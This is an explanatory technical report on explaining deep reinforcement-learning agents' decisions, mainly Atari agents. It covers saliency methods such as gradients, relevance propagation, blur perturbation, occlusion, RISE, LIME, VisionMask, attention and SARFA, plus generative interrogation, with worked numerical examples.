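# Saliency Maps and Generative Interrogation as Explanations of Reinforcement-Learning Agents

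## What does it mean to explain an agent network's decision?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by acting in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated road, and collecting rewards. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network makes the agent's decisions. It receives an observation, often an image, and outputs numbers that determine the next action. Two families of methods try to explain these decisions, since the numbers alone don't. Saliency maps are heat maps over an observation that score how much each part affects a chosen output of the network. Generative interrogation trains another network to produce observations like those the agent encounters, then searches them for ones that cause a specified response in the agent, such as a very low estimate of future reward. Researchers developed both mostly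 on Atari 2600 games, so the examples below come from those games.

### The agent loop and its quantities

At each time step until the game ends, the agent receives an observation and selects an action, and the environment returns a reward and the next observation. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained one network design on seven Atari games this way. The observation was the screen, the action was a legal move, and the reward was the change in score.

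An agent's observation contains less information than the state, which is the true situation of the environment. For an Atari game, the state fits into 1,024 bits of console memory, according to *An Atari Model Zoo* (2018), which presents a collection of trained agents for analysis. The agent never receives those bits, and different states can produce the same screen. For example, a still frame of Pong doesn't show which way the ball is moving. Mnih and colleagues therefore fed their network the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels.

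A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that maps an observation to an action or to probabilities over actions. Training aims at a policy with a high return, which is the sum of all later rewards, each one shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay:

$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The choice of discount factor $\gamma$ greatly affects how much distant rewards count. A point scored 100 steps from now adds 0.37 to the return with $\gamma = 0.99$, but only 0.006 with $\gamma = 0.95$. The work this report covers uses both settings. For an agent trained with $\gamma = 0.95$, a "dangerous" situation is one where trouble is close.

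Three more quantities follow from the return, here in the form that Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give them. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of the Q-values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action. The advantage is the difference between them:

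$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Suppose an agent can move left, stay or move right, with these invented numbers:

| Action | Q-value | Probability under the policy | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 0.1 | −4.8 |
| Stay | 5 | 0.2 | −1.8 |
| Right | 8 | 0.7 | +1.2 |

The state value is 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.8. Adding 100 to every Q-value raises the state value to 106.8 but leaves the advantages unchanged, so the agent is in a far better position but faces the same choice. If the Q-values are instead 6.7, 6.8 and 6.9, the state value barely changes, to 6.86, but moving right beats moving left by only 0.2 instead of 6. A state with a large gap between its Q-values is a critical state, because picking the wrong action there greatly reduces the expected return.

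### What the network puts out

A deep Q-network (DQN), the standard value-based agent, outputs one estimated Q-value per action. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the design in its inventors' terms. With six actions, the network returns six Q-values, and the agent takes the action with the largest, apart from occasional random moves for exploration. The network does not represent the policy separately or output the state value. Under a policy that always picks the best action, the state value equals that action's Q-value, so a reader can take the largest Q-value as the state value (8 in the table, if its Q-values still hold).

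Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward in training with 1 and every negative reward with −1 so that they could use the same training parameters for all seven games. They noted that the agent therefore cannot tell a large reward from a small one. A high Q-value from such a network predicts many scoring events soon, regardless of how many points each is worth.

Actor-critic agents have separate outputs for choosing actions and estimating value. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best known of them, A3C. Its network has a policy output (the actor) and a single number for the state value (the critic), which share all earlier layers. The actor first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each action. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum.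 Logits of 0, 0.69 and 1.95 give the probabilities in the table, to within rounding. Logits of 10, 10.69 and 11.95 give the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. Unlike Q-values, logits are not measured in units of reward. A2C has the same kinds of output but is trained differently. OpenAI explains in a post on its implementation that A2C waits for all its parallel copies of the agent to finish a stretch of play before it updates the network, whereas A3C lets each copy update on its own schedule.

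The dueling network of Wang and colleagues is an intermediate case. It outputs Q-values like a DQN, but computes them from an internal value stream and an internal advantage stream. In the version used for their experiments, the network subtracts the mean advantage before adding the two streams, so the value stream equals the plain average of the Q-values rather than the state value. For the table, that average is 5, while the state value is 6.8 under the listed probabilities and 8 under a policy that always moves right. Wang and colleagues note that the streams are off by a constant, which they accepted because training became more stable.

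### Why a decision is harder to explain than a label

A network that labels photographs learns from images paired with correct answers. If it labels a picture "robin", a person can find the bird in the picture and check whether the network relied on it. The action "move right" has no such correct answer. Its Q-value depends on everything the policy does afterwards, so the same move can be excellent for one agent and poor for another that follows it up badly. The reason for an action may therefore lie in a later step of the sequence.

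Rewards may also arrive thousands of time steps after the action that earned them, as Mnih and colleagues point out. A DQN handles this delay by learning from its own estimates: it moves the Q-value of an action toward the immediate reward plus the discounted best Q-value of the next state. If the reward is 0, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the next state's best Q-value is 8, the target is 7.92. If that 8 is wrong, the error spreads to the estimates for earlier states, so the reason the network rates a harmless-looking frame highly may be a mistake about a later frame.

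An explanation can describe the general scene correctly and still miss the reason for a decision when that reason is a small detail. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, observe that similar-looking states often call for different actions. In their example, the submarine game Seaquest, surfacing with a rescued diver on board refills the air supply, but surfacing without one loses a life. The right action therefore depends on the few pixels that show whether a diver is on board.

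The hardest complication for most of what follows is that an agent's output mixes how good the situation is with which action is best. Wang and colleagues showed the difference in Enduro, a racing game, by making one saliency map for the value stream and another for the advantage stream. The value map lit up the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and the score. On the same frame, with no car ahead, the advantage map was nearly blank because steering hardly mattered. When a car was directly in front, the advantage map lit up too. Someone who saw only the value map could conclude that the agent steers by the horizon, which the advantage map does not support.

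### Two questions

One way to explain an agent network's decision is to find which parts of a given observation affected its action. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) removed information from one small region of the frame and measured how much the policy changed. More generally, a saliency map holds the observation $o$ fixed and scores each part $i$ by how strongly $f(o)$, the chosen output of the network, responds to that part. Someone has to supply $o$, and the map covers only one moment. The agents in the 2018 study had a memory layer that carried information over from earlier frames, so part of the basis for an action could lie outside the mapped frame. Greydanus and colleagues acknowledged this and ran only preliminary experiments on memory.

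The other question is which observations would make the agent give a particular response. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) look, for example, for scenes in which a driving agent rates slamming on the brakes as its only option, or rates every action as bad. They define a target function $T$ that is low when the agent responds as specified, then search for an observation $o$ that minimizes $T(f(o))$. They use a trained generator to keep $o$ similar to observations the agent could encounter. Rupprecht and colleagues stress that saliency methods, by contrast, always need an input to start from.

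A saliency map of a recorded frame is about a situation that occurred, but even many such maps can't reveal a danger that nobody recorded. A generated state may show such a danger, but it may also show a scene that the game can never produce, on which the network's output means little. Methods that generate counterfactual states combine features of both approaches. They start from a given observation, as saliency maps do, and search for a slightly changed version in which the agent would act differently.

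### Three standards for an answer

Suppose a saliency map of a Pong agent highlights the ball, and someone says "the agent moved up because of the ball". That explanation can be right or wrong in more than one way.

An explanation of an agent network's decision has fidelity if it reflects what the network computes. A saliency map lacks fidelity if a network that had learned nothing would produce the same map. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) tests this by scrambling the network's learned parameters and checking whether the maps change. Maps that barely change cannot reflect what the agent learned. A second test in the paper, the insertion metric, evaluates how the maps rank pixels. Some methods have fidelity by construction. *STACHE* (2025) searches exactly through neighbouring states and claims complete fidelity to the policy, but it requires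 an environment whose states break down into discrete factors, which raw screen images do not provide.

The sentence can also be right or wrong about behaviour, meaning whether the agent would have moved differently if the ball had been elsewhere in the actual game. A faithful saliency map does not settle this. It may correctly show that the network reacts to a blurred ball, but no game of Pong contains a blurred ball. A sentence can also describe behaviour correctly but be wrong about the network. "The agent keeps its paddle level with the ball" might fit every recorded match even if the network responds to the opponent's paddle, which happens to follow the ball too. The two accounts would predict different moves only against an opponent who plays in some other way.

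An explanation may or may not help the person who receives it, for example to predict the agent's next move or decide whether to trust it. Being helpful is easy to confuse with being convincing. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) follows the wider literature on explanation in distinguishing fidelity from "persuasibility", which is user satisfaction. A vivid saliency map can satisfy users and still be false. Of the 238 papers that the survey counts as explainable reinforcement learning proper, only 55 include a user study of any kind, so for most methods nobody has measured what people do with the explanation.

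### Origins and neighbours

Saliency maps came to reinforcement learning from image classification. In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues proposed colouring each pixel by the gradient of the classifier's output, which is how much the output would change if the pixel changed very slightly. Wang and colleagues and Zahavy and colleagues applied this to DQN-type agents in papers that circulated in 2015 and 2016, calling the results Jacobian maps (the Jacobian is the table of all such gradients). Greydanus and colleagues found the quality of these maps generally poor and replaced the gradient with a local blur. This takes more computation, as *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (2019) notes, but the images are clearer. Generative interrogation developed from activation maximisation, which synthesises an image that activates a chosen neuron or class as strongly as possible. Rupprecht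 and colleagues could find no earlier use of it on reinforcement-learning agents. By 2020 Atrey and colleagues had begun to test experimentally the explanations that people drew from saliency maps, and *STACHE* cites their work in saying that such maps "can be unreliable".

The survey by Saulières, which first circulated in 2025 and covers papers up to 2024, indicates how large these families are. It sorts methods by what they explain: 176 works explain a whole policy, 90 a single action and 13 a sequence of play, with some works counted more than once. Saliency maps are the most common way to explain single actions, with 32 works. Fifteen of these use attention, a component inside the network that weights parts of the image, while ten alter the input and seven use gradients. The paper by Rupprecht and colleagues falls under whole policies, in a group of eight works on critical states. That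 group is also varied: some of the works look for the states that mattered most in training, and one takes counterexamples from formal verification. Counterfactual states account for five works.

Much of the field, 88 works, instead replaces or imitates the network with a policy that people can read, such as a decision tree or a short program. These imitations can also be unfaithful, because a tree that copies an agent on most states may differ from it on the rest. With saliency maps and generated states, researchers at least examine the original network. The literature makes it hard to say which approach explains an agent best, because only 55 of the 238 papers compare their method with another explanation method.

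## How is a saliency map computed for an agent?

Saliency methods differ in how they measure each pixel's effect on a chosen network output, such as the Q-value of the agent's action. Gradient methods calculate the effect of a tiny change to each pixel. Relevance propagation works backwards through the network and divides the output among the pixels. Perturbation methods alter part of the image and run the network again. Some agents also contain attention layers, whose weights can be displayed as a map.

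A small invented network shows how much the results can differ. It receives two pixels, A and B. Its two hidden units compute max(0, A + 2B) and max(0, 3A − 2B), where the max(0, …) step is called a ReLU. The Q-value is twice the first unit minus the second. With both pixels at full brightness (1), the hidden units equal 3 and 1, so the Q-value is 5.

### Gradient maps

A network's Q-value is a complicated function of the image, but close to one particular image $s_0$ a straight-line approximation describes it well. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, write the approximation as

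$$Q(s,a) \approx w^\top s + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial s}\right|_{s_0}$$

The saliency map is the vector $w$, which has one entry per pixel. A large entry means that even a slight change to that pixel affects the Q-value. One forward and one backward pass through the network give all the entries at once, so this method takes less computation than any other way to make a map of an existing agent.

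In the small network, the gradient is −1 for pixel A and 6 for pixel B. The −1 means that darkening A should raise the Q-value, and dimming A from 1 to 0.9 does raise it from 5 to 5.1. But turning A fully black lowers the Q-value to 4, because the second hidden unit reaches zero and stops responding. The gradient is therefore correct for tiny changes to A but has the wrong sign for removing it. This matters in games, where pixels usually change by large amounts as objects appear, vanish and move.

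A second problem is that the gradient treats every pixel as free to change independently. A DQN receives four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 brightness values. Suppose that changing one value by 0.01 shifts the Q-value by 0.0001 on average. Changing all of them by 0.01, each in the direction that raises the Q-value, then raises it by about 2.8 if the straight-line approximation holds. The result is the original frame covered in faint speckle, which no Atari game would draw. Greydanus and colleagues argue that gradient maps are hard to interpret because following the gradient tends to lead away from realistic images. The map accurately describes the network's sensitivity, but much of that sensitivity may be to changes that never happen in play.

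Several methods modify the gradient to get cleaner pictures. In an ordinary backward pass, the gradient stops at any ReLU that was inactive. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues introduced in 2015, also discards any negative signal that reaches a ReLU. In the small network, it drops the second hidden unit because that unit lowers the Q-value, and gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 4. The score for A has changed sign, so the map no longer gives the network's true sensitivity to that pixel.

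Grad-CAM uses feature maps, the grids of numbers that an image-processing layer outputs. As Saulières describes it, Grad-CAM uses the gradient of one action's output to weight each feature map, adds the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero. It requires no retraining or change to the network, and four of the seven gradient-based works in his survey use it. The feature maps usually have a lower resolution than the frame, so Grad-CAM highlights areas rather than individual pixels.

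Researchers still use plain gradients, sometimes for purposes other than explanation. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the gradient of the Q-value with respect to the observation and masks all pixels except those with the largest gradients. The masked images help train the agent to represent the parts of a scene that are relevant to how the scene changes.

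### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, divides up the output itself instead of measuring sensitivity. It starts with the output value, say a Q-value of 5, and passes shares of it back to the units in the layer below according to how much each contributed. Those units pass their shares back in the same way until the pixels hold the whole amount. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the general rule as

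$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}} R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$ in the upper layer, and $q_{ij}$ measures how much unit $i$ in the lower layer contributed to it. The fractions for each upper unit add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. *What is relevant in a text document?*, which applies the method to text classifiers, calls this the conservation principle. Each possible output has its own relevance map, so a researcher can make one for "move left" and another for "move right" from the same frame.

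The choice of $q_{ij}$ greatly affects the map. For Atari agents, Beylier and colleagues count only positive contributions, so $q_{ij}$ is a unit's activation times its connection weight, or zero if that product is negative. In the small network, the first hidden unit contributes 6 to the Q-value and the second contributes −1, so the first receives all the relevance, which is 5. Pixels A and B contribute 1 and 2 to that hidden unit, so A receives 1.67 and B receives 3.33.

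This rule fails for black pixels. A black pixel has the value 0, so it contributes 0 and can never receive relevance, even if the agent depends on that part of the screen being empty. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), which applied relevance propagation to a DQN playing Atari games, therefore used a different rule in the lowest layer. That rule splits relevance by the squares of the connection weights, regardless of how bright the pixels are. The squares for A and B are 1 and 4, so their shares become 1 and 4. The maps from both rules add up to 5, as conservation requires, but they assign different relevance to A, so conservation doesn't show that a map divides the output correctly.

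Beylier and colleagues chose relevance propagation as their main method because its maps are typically sharper than gradient maps and it takes less computation than perturbation. They add a step to it, stopping at the last hidden layer to keep the smallest set of units that together hold at least 90% of the relevance. They compute a separate pixel map for each of these units, weight each map by its unit's relevance, and add up the scores within each labelled object, such as the ball or the paddle. Averaging over 50 frames gives one number per object, which they can compare between agents or follow through training. Someone has to decide beforehand which objects to label, and a relation such as the distance between the ball and the paddle is hard to label.

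### Blurring one region at a time

Perturbation methods visibly change part of the image and rerun the network. The best-known one for game-playing agents is the 2018 method of Greydanus and colleagues, who wanted to remove information from a region without adding any. Painting a grey square over the region would add information, because the square has its own colour and edges. In their example, a grey square could make an image classifier more confident that the image shows an elephant.

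They use a local blur instead. They first blur the whole frame $I_t$, with a blur width of 3 pixels, to get a second image $\tilde{I}_t$. They then mix the two images into the perturbed frame $I'_t$:

$$I'_t = I_t + M_{ij} \odot (\tilde{I}_t - I_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask $M_{ij}$ is a two-dimensional Gaussian with variance 25, centred on the pixel at $(i,j)$. If the mask peaks at 1, the centre pixel takes its blurred value completely. A pixel 5 steps away takes 61% of its new value from the blurred image, and one 10 steps away takes 14%. For example, a pixel 5 steps away with brightness 1 and blurred value 0.1 becomes 0.45. In Pong, blurring the ball gives the network less precise information about its position.

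The perturbed frame then goes through the network in place of the original, while all earlier frames stay as they were. The saliency of the location is half the squared distance between the two sets of logits:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

Here $\pi_u$ stands for the logits, $I_{1:t}$ for the original frames up to time $t$, and $I'_{1:t}$ for the same frames with the last one perturbed. Suppose the logits for left, stay and right are 0, 0.69 and 1.95, and a blur changes them to 0.2, 0.69 and 1.55. The differences are 0.2, 0 and −0.4, so the score is ½ × (0.04 + 0 + 0.16) = 0.1. Greydanus and colleagues also tried using the final action probabilities, but the logits gave sharper maps.

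Squaring removes the sign of each change, so a blur that raised the logit for "right" by 0.4 and lowered the one for "left" by 0.2 would also score 0.1, although it would make the agent more likely to move right. A bright spot therefore shows that a region affects the policy, but not whether the region makes the chosen action more or less likely. The score also includes changes to the logits of actions that the agent did not take.

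Greydanus and colleagues compute a separate map for the critic's state value:

$$S_{V^\pi}(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert V^\pi(I_{1:t}) - V^\pi(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

If a blur lowers the critic's value estimate from 6.8 to 6.3, the score is 0.125. The policy and value outputs come from the same forward pass, so the second map requires no extra passes. In most of the pictures, the policy map is blue and the value map is red. Logits and values have different units, so a score of 0.125 for the critic and 0.1 for the policy does not mean that the region matters more to the critic.

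The change in logits approximates the gradient in one direction, from the original frame toward its locally blurred version. Greydanus and colleagues hypothesise that restricting the direction in this way makes their maps easier to interpret. The game itself doesn't blur frames like this, but a local blur is closer to a meaningful change than speckle across the whole screen.

Scoring every pixel of an 80 by 80 frame would take 6,400 perturbed forward passes. To reduce the computation, the method centres the blur on every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 16 × 16 = 256 passes, plus one for the original frame. It then enlarges the 16 by 16 grid of scores to the size of the game screen. The grid is unlikely to miss a small object, because neighbouring blurs overlap. Away from the edges, every pixel is within two pixels of a blur centre in each direction, and it takes at least 85% of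 its value from the blurred image when the blur is at that centre. However, the map can't separate two objects that are only a few pixels apart.

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, by Huber, Limmer and André, reports that a blur map of an 84 by 84 input took 5.8 seconds on an Nvidia GTX Titan X graphics card with a blur at every second pixel, and 2.6 seconds with a blur at every third. Both times work out to about 3.3 milliseconds per pass. At that rate, 256 passes for one frame would take a little under a second, and the 512,000 passes for a video of a 2,000-frame game would take roughly half an hour.

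The formula also cannot detect when an agent depends on something being absent. Blurring an area of uniform colour leaves it unchanged, so an empty stretch of road scores zero even if the agent speeds up because the road is empty. To test for this dependence, a researcher has to add an object instead.

### Other ways to remove information

The oldest and simplest perturbation is occlusion, which slides a square patch of constant colour across the frame. Huber and colleagues score each patch using the action that the agent chose in the original frame. Apart from a constant, the score is that action's original Q-value minus its Q-value with the patch in place. The score can be negative, and it doesn't depend on the Q-values of the other actions. In the small network, blackening A gives a score of 1, and blackening B gives 6. Black is close to the background colour of most Atari games, so a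 black patch there has much the same effect as deleting what it covers, but on a light background it would look like a new object.

Iyer and colleagues remove whole objects instead of patches. Their program finds each object by template matching, which means sliding a small reference picture across the frame and looking for places that match. It then paints the object over in the background colour and recalculates the Q-value:

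$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

Here $s_o$ is the frame without the object. If the Q-value is 8 with a ghost on the screen and 11 without it, the ghost's score is −3. Iyer and colleagues call an object with a positive score "good" and one with a negative score "bad", because they take the good object to give the agent future reward. A positive score shows only that the network's estimate of future reward is higher when the object is visible. They say the method takes 2*k* forward passes for *k* objects, but *k* + 1 would be enough, since the Q-value of the original frame has to be computed only once. The method also requires a template for each kind of object and cannot score anything that doesn't match one.

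Patches, blurs and object masks all remove one thing at a time. Suppose an agent retreats if at least one of two enemies is near. Removing either enemy changes nothing, because the other is still there, so both score zero even though together they explain the retreat. Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation (RISE) avoids this by hiding many areas at once. It generates a coarse grid of ones and zeros, in which each cell is 1 with probability $p$, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the frame and multiplies the frame by it. Cells with a zero turn black. After repeating this for $N$ random masks $M_k$, it gives each pixel $\lambda$ the score

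$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{p \cdot N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} q(I \odot M_k)\, M_k(\lambda)$$

where $q$ is the Q-value of the originally chosen action. A pixel scores highly if the Q-value tends to be high when that pixel is visible. Take four masks that produce Q-values of 6, 8, 1 and 3, with $p = 0.5$. A pixel visible only under the first two masks scores (6 + 8) / 2 = 7, while one visible only under the first and third scores (6 + 1) / 2 = 3.5. With so few masks, the second pixel's score depends heavily on what else happened to be visible. Huber and colleagues tested between 500 and 3,000 masks, and a map with 3,000 took about 5 seconds.

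Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME) also hides random combinations, but it first divides the frame into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It blackens different sets of superpixels, records the agent's output for each, and fits a simple linear model that predicts the output from which superpixels are present. As Saulières explains, altered images closer to the original count more in the fit. The linear model's weights become the saliency scores. Every pixel in a superpixel receives the same score, so if one superpixel contains both the ball and part of the wall, the map can't distinguish them. The algorithm used to divide the frame also affects how long a map takes to compute. In the timings by Huber and colleagues, the slowest settings took 3.9 seconds per map with one standard algorithm and 33.6 seconds with another.

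Another option is to train a second network to produce the map. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, argue that local perturbations ignore the joint effect of several features, so the highlighted pixels may not be enough to lead the agent to its action. Their system, VisionMask, takes a frame $s$ and outputs a mask $m_i$ for each action $i$, with values between 0 and 1. It then builds a frame that keeps only the highlighted pixels:

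$$s_i = s \odot m_i + r \odot (1 - m_i)$$

The reference value $r$ replaces the removed pixels. Zuo and colleagues tried several values, and the background colour worked best. Training rewards the mask for the chosen action if the agent still picks that action from the reduced frame. It also rewards masks if the agent is nearly indifferent between actions when it sees only the pixels outside them. A third term controls the size of the masks, because otherwise they could simply highlight the whole frame.

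VisionMask therefore looks for pixels that are sufficient for an action, while occlusion looks for pixels whose loss changes the output. In the example with two enemies, showing either enemy would be sufficient, so a small mask might highlight just one of them. Training can also find a set of pixels that produces the right action only because the reduced frame is unlike anything in the game. Zuo and colleagues criticise earlier methods for not guaranteeing that a perturbed frame is physically meaningful, but VisionMask doesn't guarantee this either when it replaces most of the screen with background.

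SARFA, a method designed for reinforcement-learning agents, has no fixed perturbation. It changes the score so that it concentrates on the chosen action.

### Attention layers inside the agent

An attention layer calculates a weight for each location in the image as part of choosing the action, so a map of these weights comes from the agent's own computation. *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks* (George, 2021) describes a well-known design by Mott and colleagues. An image-processing network produces two lists of numbers for each location, called a key and a value. Another part of the agent produces a query, a list of the same length as a key. The layer multiplies the query with each key to get one score per location, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 3, 0 and 0 become weights of 0.91,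 0.045 and 0.045. The layer then multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum to the part of the network that chooses the action. To make the map, a researcher enlarges the weights to the size of the frame and lays them over it.

Computing an attention map does not require removing pixels or running extra forward passes. A large weight does not guarantee a large influence, because even a weight of 0.91 passes on almost nothing if the value at that location is close to zero. Each location also summarises a wider patch of the screen, and may include earlier frames because the image-processing network in this design has a memory. The usefulness of the maps can also depend on the rest of the agent. George replaced the memory layer that follows the attention layer with a transformer, another type of network for sequences. The new agents played well, but he judged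 that their attention maps did not explain the actions well enough.

The larger restriction is that the attention layer must be trained together with the agent. Zuo and colleagues point out that such methods therefore cannot explain an existing agent that lacks this layer. The table compares this requirement with those of the other methods.

| Method | What replaces the removed pixels | Access needed | Work per map |
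|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Nothing is removed | The network's weights | One forward and one backward pass |
| Relevance propagation | Nothing is removed | Weights and the activity of every layer | One forward pass and one sweep back |
| Local blur | A blurred copy of the region | Frames in, logits and state value out | 256 perturbed passes at Greydanus's settings |
| Occlusion | A constant colour | Frames in, Q-values out | One pass per patch |
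| Object masking | The background colour | Frames in, Q-values out, plus object templates | About one pass per object |
| RISE | Black, in random areas | Frames in, Q-values out | 500 to 3,000 passes in the tests by Huber and colleagues |
| LIME | Black, in random superpixels | Frames in, outputs out | 1,000 to 3,000 passes in the same tests |
| VisionMask | The background colour | Gradients through the agent in training, then only frames and actions | One pass of the second network |
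| Attention | Nothing is removed | A suitable layer in the agent from the start | None beyond normal play |

Perturbation methods need only an agent's inputs and numerical outputs, so researchers often describe them as working on any agent. If a company reveals only which action its agent took, though, a researcher can see when a blur changes the action but can't compute any of the scores above.

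### Agents with memory

The agents that Greydanus and colleagues studied receive one frame at a time and carry information between frames in the cell state of an LSTM (long short-term memory) layer. Blurring the ball in the current frame does not erase information about the ball from the cell state. A low saliency score for the ball can therefore mean either that the agent doesn't use the ball's position or that it can work out the position from memory.

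When a DQN agent receives four stacked frames, a gradient map scores every pixel in all four. With a perturbation, the researcher has to choose which frames to alter. If the researcher hides a ball in only the latest frame, for example, it is still visible in the other three.

Greydanus and colleagues measured the importance of memory directly by perturbing the cell state. They could not meaningfully blur its 256 numbers, which have no spatial arrangement, so they reduced the magnitude of the whole cell state by 1% and measured how much the policy changed. This slightly weakens the memory relative to the information from the current frame. The method gives one score per time step, which shows when memory matters but not what it contains.

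In Pong and Breakout, the score peaked just before the ball reached the paddle, while the pattern in Space Invaders was less clear. The peaks could mean that the agents rely on memory most when they are about to hit the ball, perhaps to judge its speed. Greydanus and colleagues called the results preliminary and suggested that the policy might instead be most sensitive to any perturbation at that moment, because a small difference in the paddle's position then decides whether it hits the ball. Shrinking the information from the current frame by 1% as well could separate the two explanations. If both scores peaked together, the peak would reflect this general sensitivity rather than a special role for memory.

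## Does the map explain the action, the value or the return?

A saliency map explains whichever output its score measures, so two correct maps of one frame can highlight different regions. Suppose an agent estimates Q-values of 2, 1 and 0 for actions 1, 2 and 3, and takes action 1. A researcher perturbs three regions of the frame, one at a time. Perturbing region A lowers all three Q-values by 1, perhaps because the region shows how many lives remain. Perturbing region B lowers only action 1's Q-value, by 2. Perturbing region C raises only action 3's Q-value, by 2.

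The scores described so far produce three different maps. Greydanus and colleagues use half the squared change in the logits. If we apply the same score to these Q-values, it is ½ × (1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5 for A and ½ × 2² = 2 for both B and C. To map the state value, we can take it to be the largest Q-value. This falls from 2 to 1 under A and B and stays at 2 under C, so half its squared change is 0.5 for A and B and 0 for C. Iyer and colleagues use the drop in the chosen action's Q-value, which is 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C.

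All three maps highlight A, although A doesn't affect which action the agent chooses. Lowering every Q-value by 1 reduces the estimated value of the agent's situation but leaves the differences between them unchanged.

### Scoring the chosen action

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to leave out such regions. In their main example, the chess program Stockfish moves a white bishop to b6, where it traps Black's rook and queen. The white queen plays no part in this tactic, but removing it changes the Q-values of all moves by a similar amount, so both earlier methods highlight it. Removing a black pawn on c6 makes a different bishop move more attractive. This changes the policy, so the squared difference highlights the pawn as well.

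SARFA first turns the Q-values into shares with a softmax. With $b$ running over all the actions, the share of the chosen action $\hat a$ in state $s$ is

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)}}$$

The method then measures how far this share falls in the perturbed state $s'$:

$$\Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

Puri and colleagues call the property behind this term specificity. In the example, action 1 starts with a share of 0.665. Perturbing A doesn't change the share, so $\Delta p$ is 0. Perturbing B reduces it to 0.212, so $\Delta p$ is 0.453. Perturbing C reduces it to 0.422, so $\Delta p$ is 0.243, but only because the Q-value of action 3 rises while that of action 1 stays at 2.

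A second term, for relevance, reduces the score of regions like C. SARFA leaves out the chosen action and applies a softmax to the remaining Q-values, which gives a distribution $P_{\text{rem}}$ over the other actions. It compares this distribution before and after the perturbation using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they move apart:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_{a \neq \hat a} P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}$$

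Perturbing A or B leaves the balance between actions 2 and 3 unchanged, so $D_{KL}$ is 0 and $K$ is 1. Perturbing C changes their shares from 0.731 and 0.269 to 0.269 and 0.731. This makes $D_{KL}$ 0.462 and $K$ 0.684. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two terms, which is low if either of them is low:

$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

For B, this is 2 × 1 × 0.453 / 1.453 = 0.62. For C, it is 2 × 0.684 × 0.243 / 0.927 = 0.36.

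| Region | Effect of the perturbation | Half the squared change in Q-values | Half the squared change in state value | Drop in the chosen Q-value | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All Q-values fall by 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| B | Action 1 falls by 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.62 |
| C | Action 3 rises by 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |

The squared change in Q-values responds to a change in any action's value, so it can't distinguish B from C. The state-value score responds to how good the situation looks and can't distinguish A from B. The drop in the chosen action's Q-value doesn't depend on the other actions, so it counts a general decline as relevant to the choice and fails to detect C. Only SARFA compares the chosen action with its alternatives.

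The appendix of *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* gives $K$ as the KL divergence itself. With that formula, B would score 0 and C 0.32, which reverses SARFA's ranking. Anyone reimplementing the method should use the original definition.

### How well SARFA isolates the choice

It is debatable whether C deserves a lower score than B. Perturbing C leaves actions 1 and 3 tied, so C is part of why the agent prefers action 1 to action 3. Someone who asks "why not action 3?" would want the map to show C clearly. Puri and colleagues consider such features, like the pawn on c6, irrelevant to the chosen move. SARFA's score of 0.36 is a compromise, since the specificity term still responds to C.

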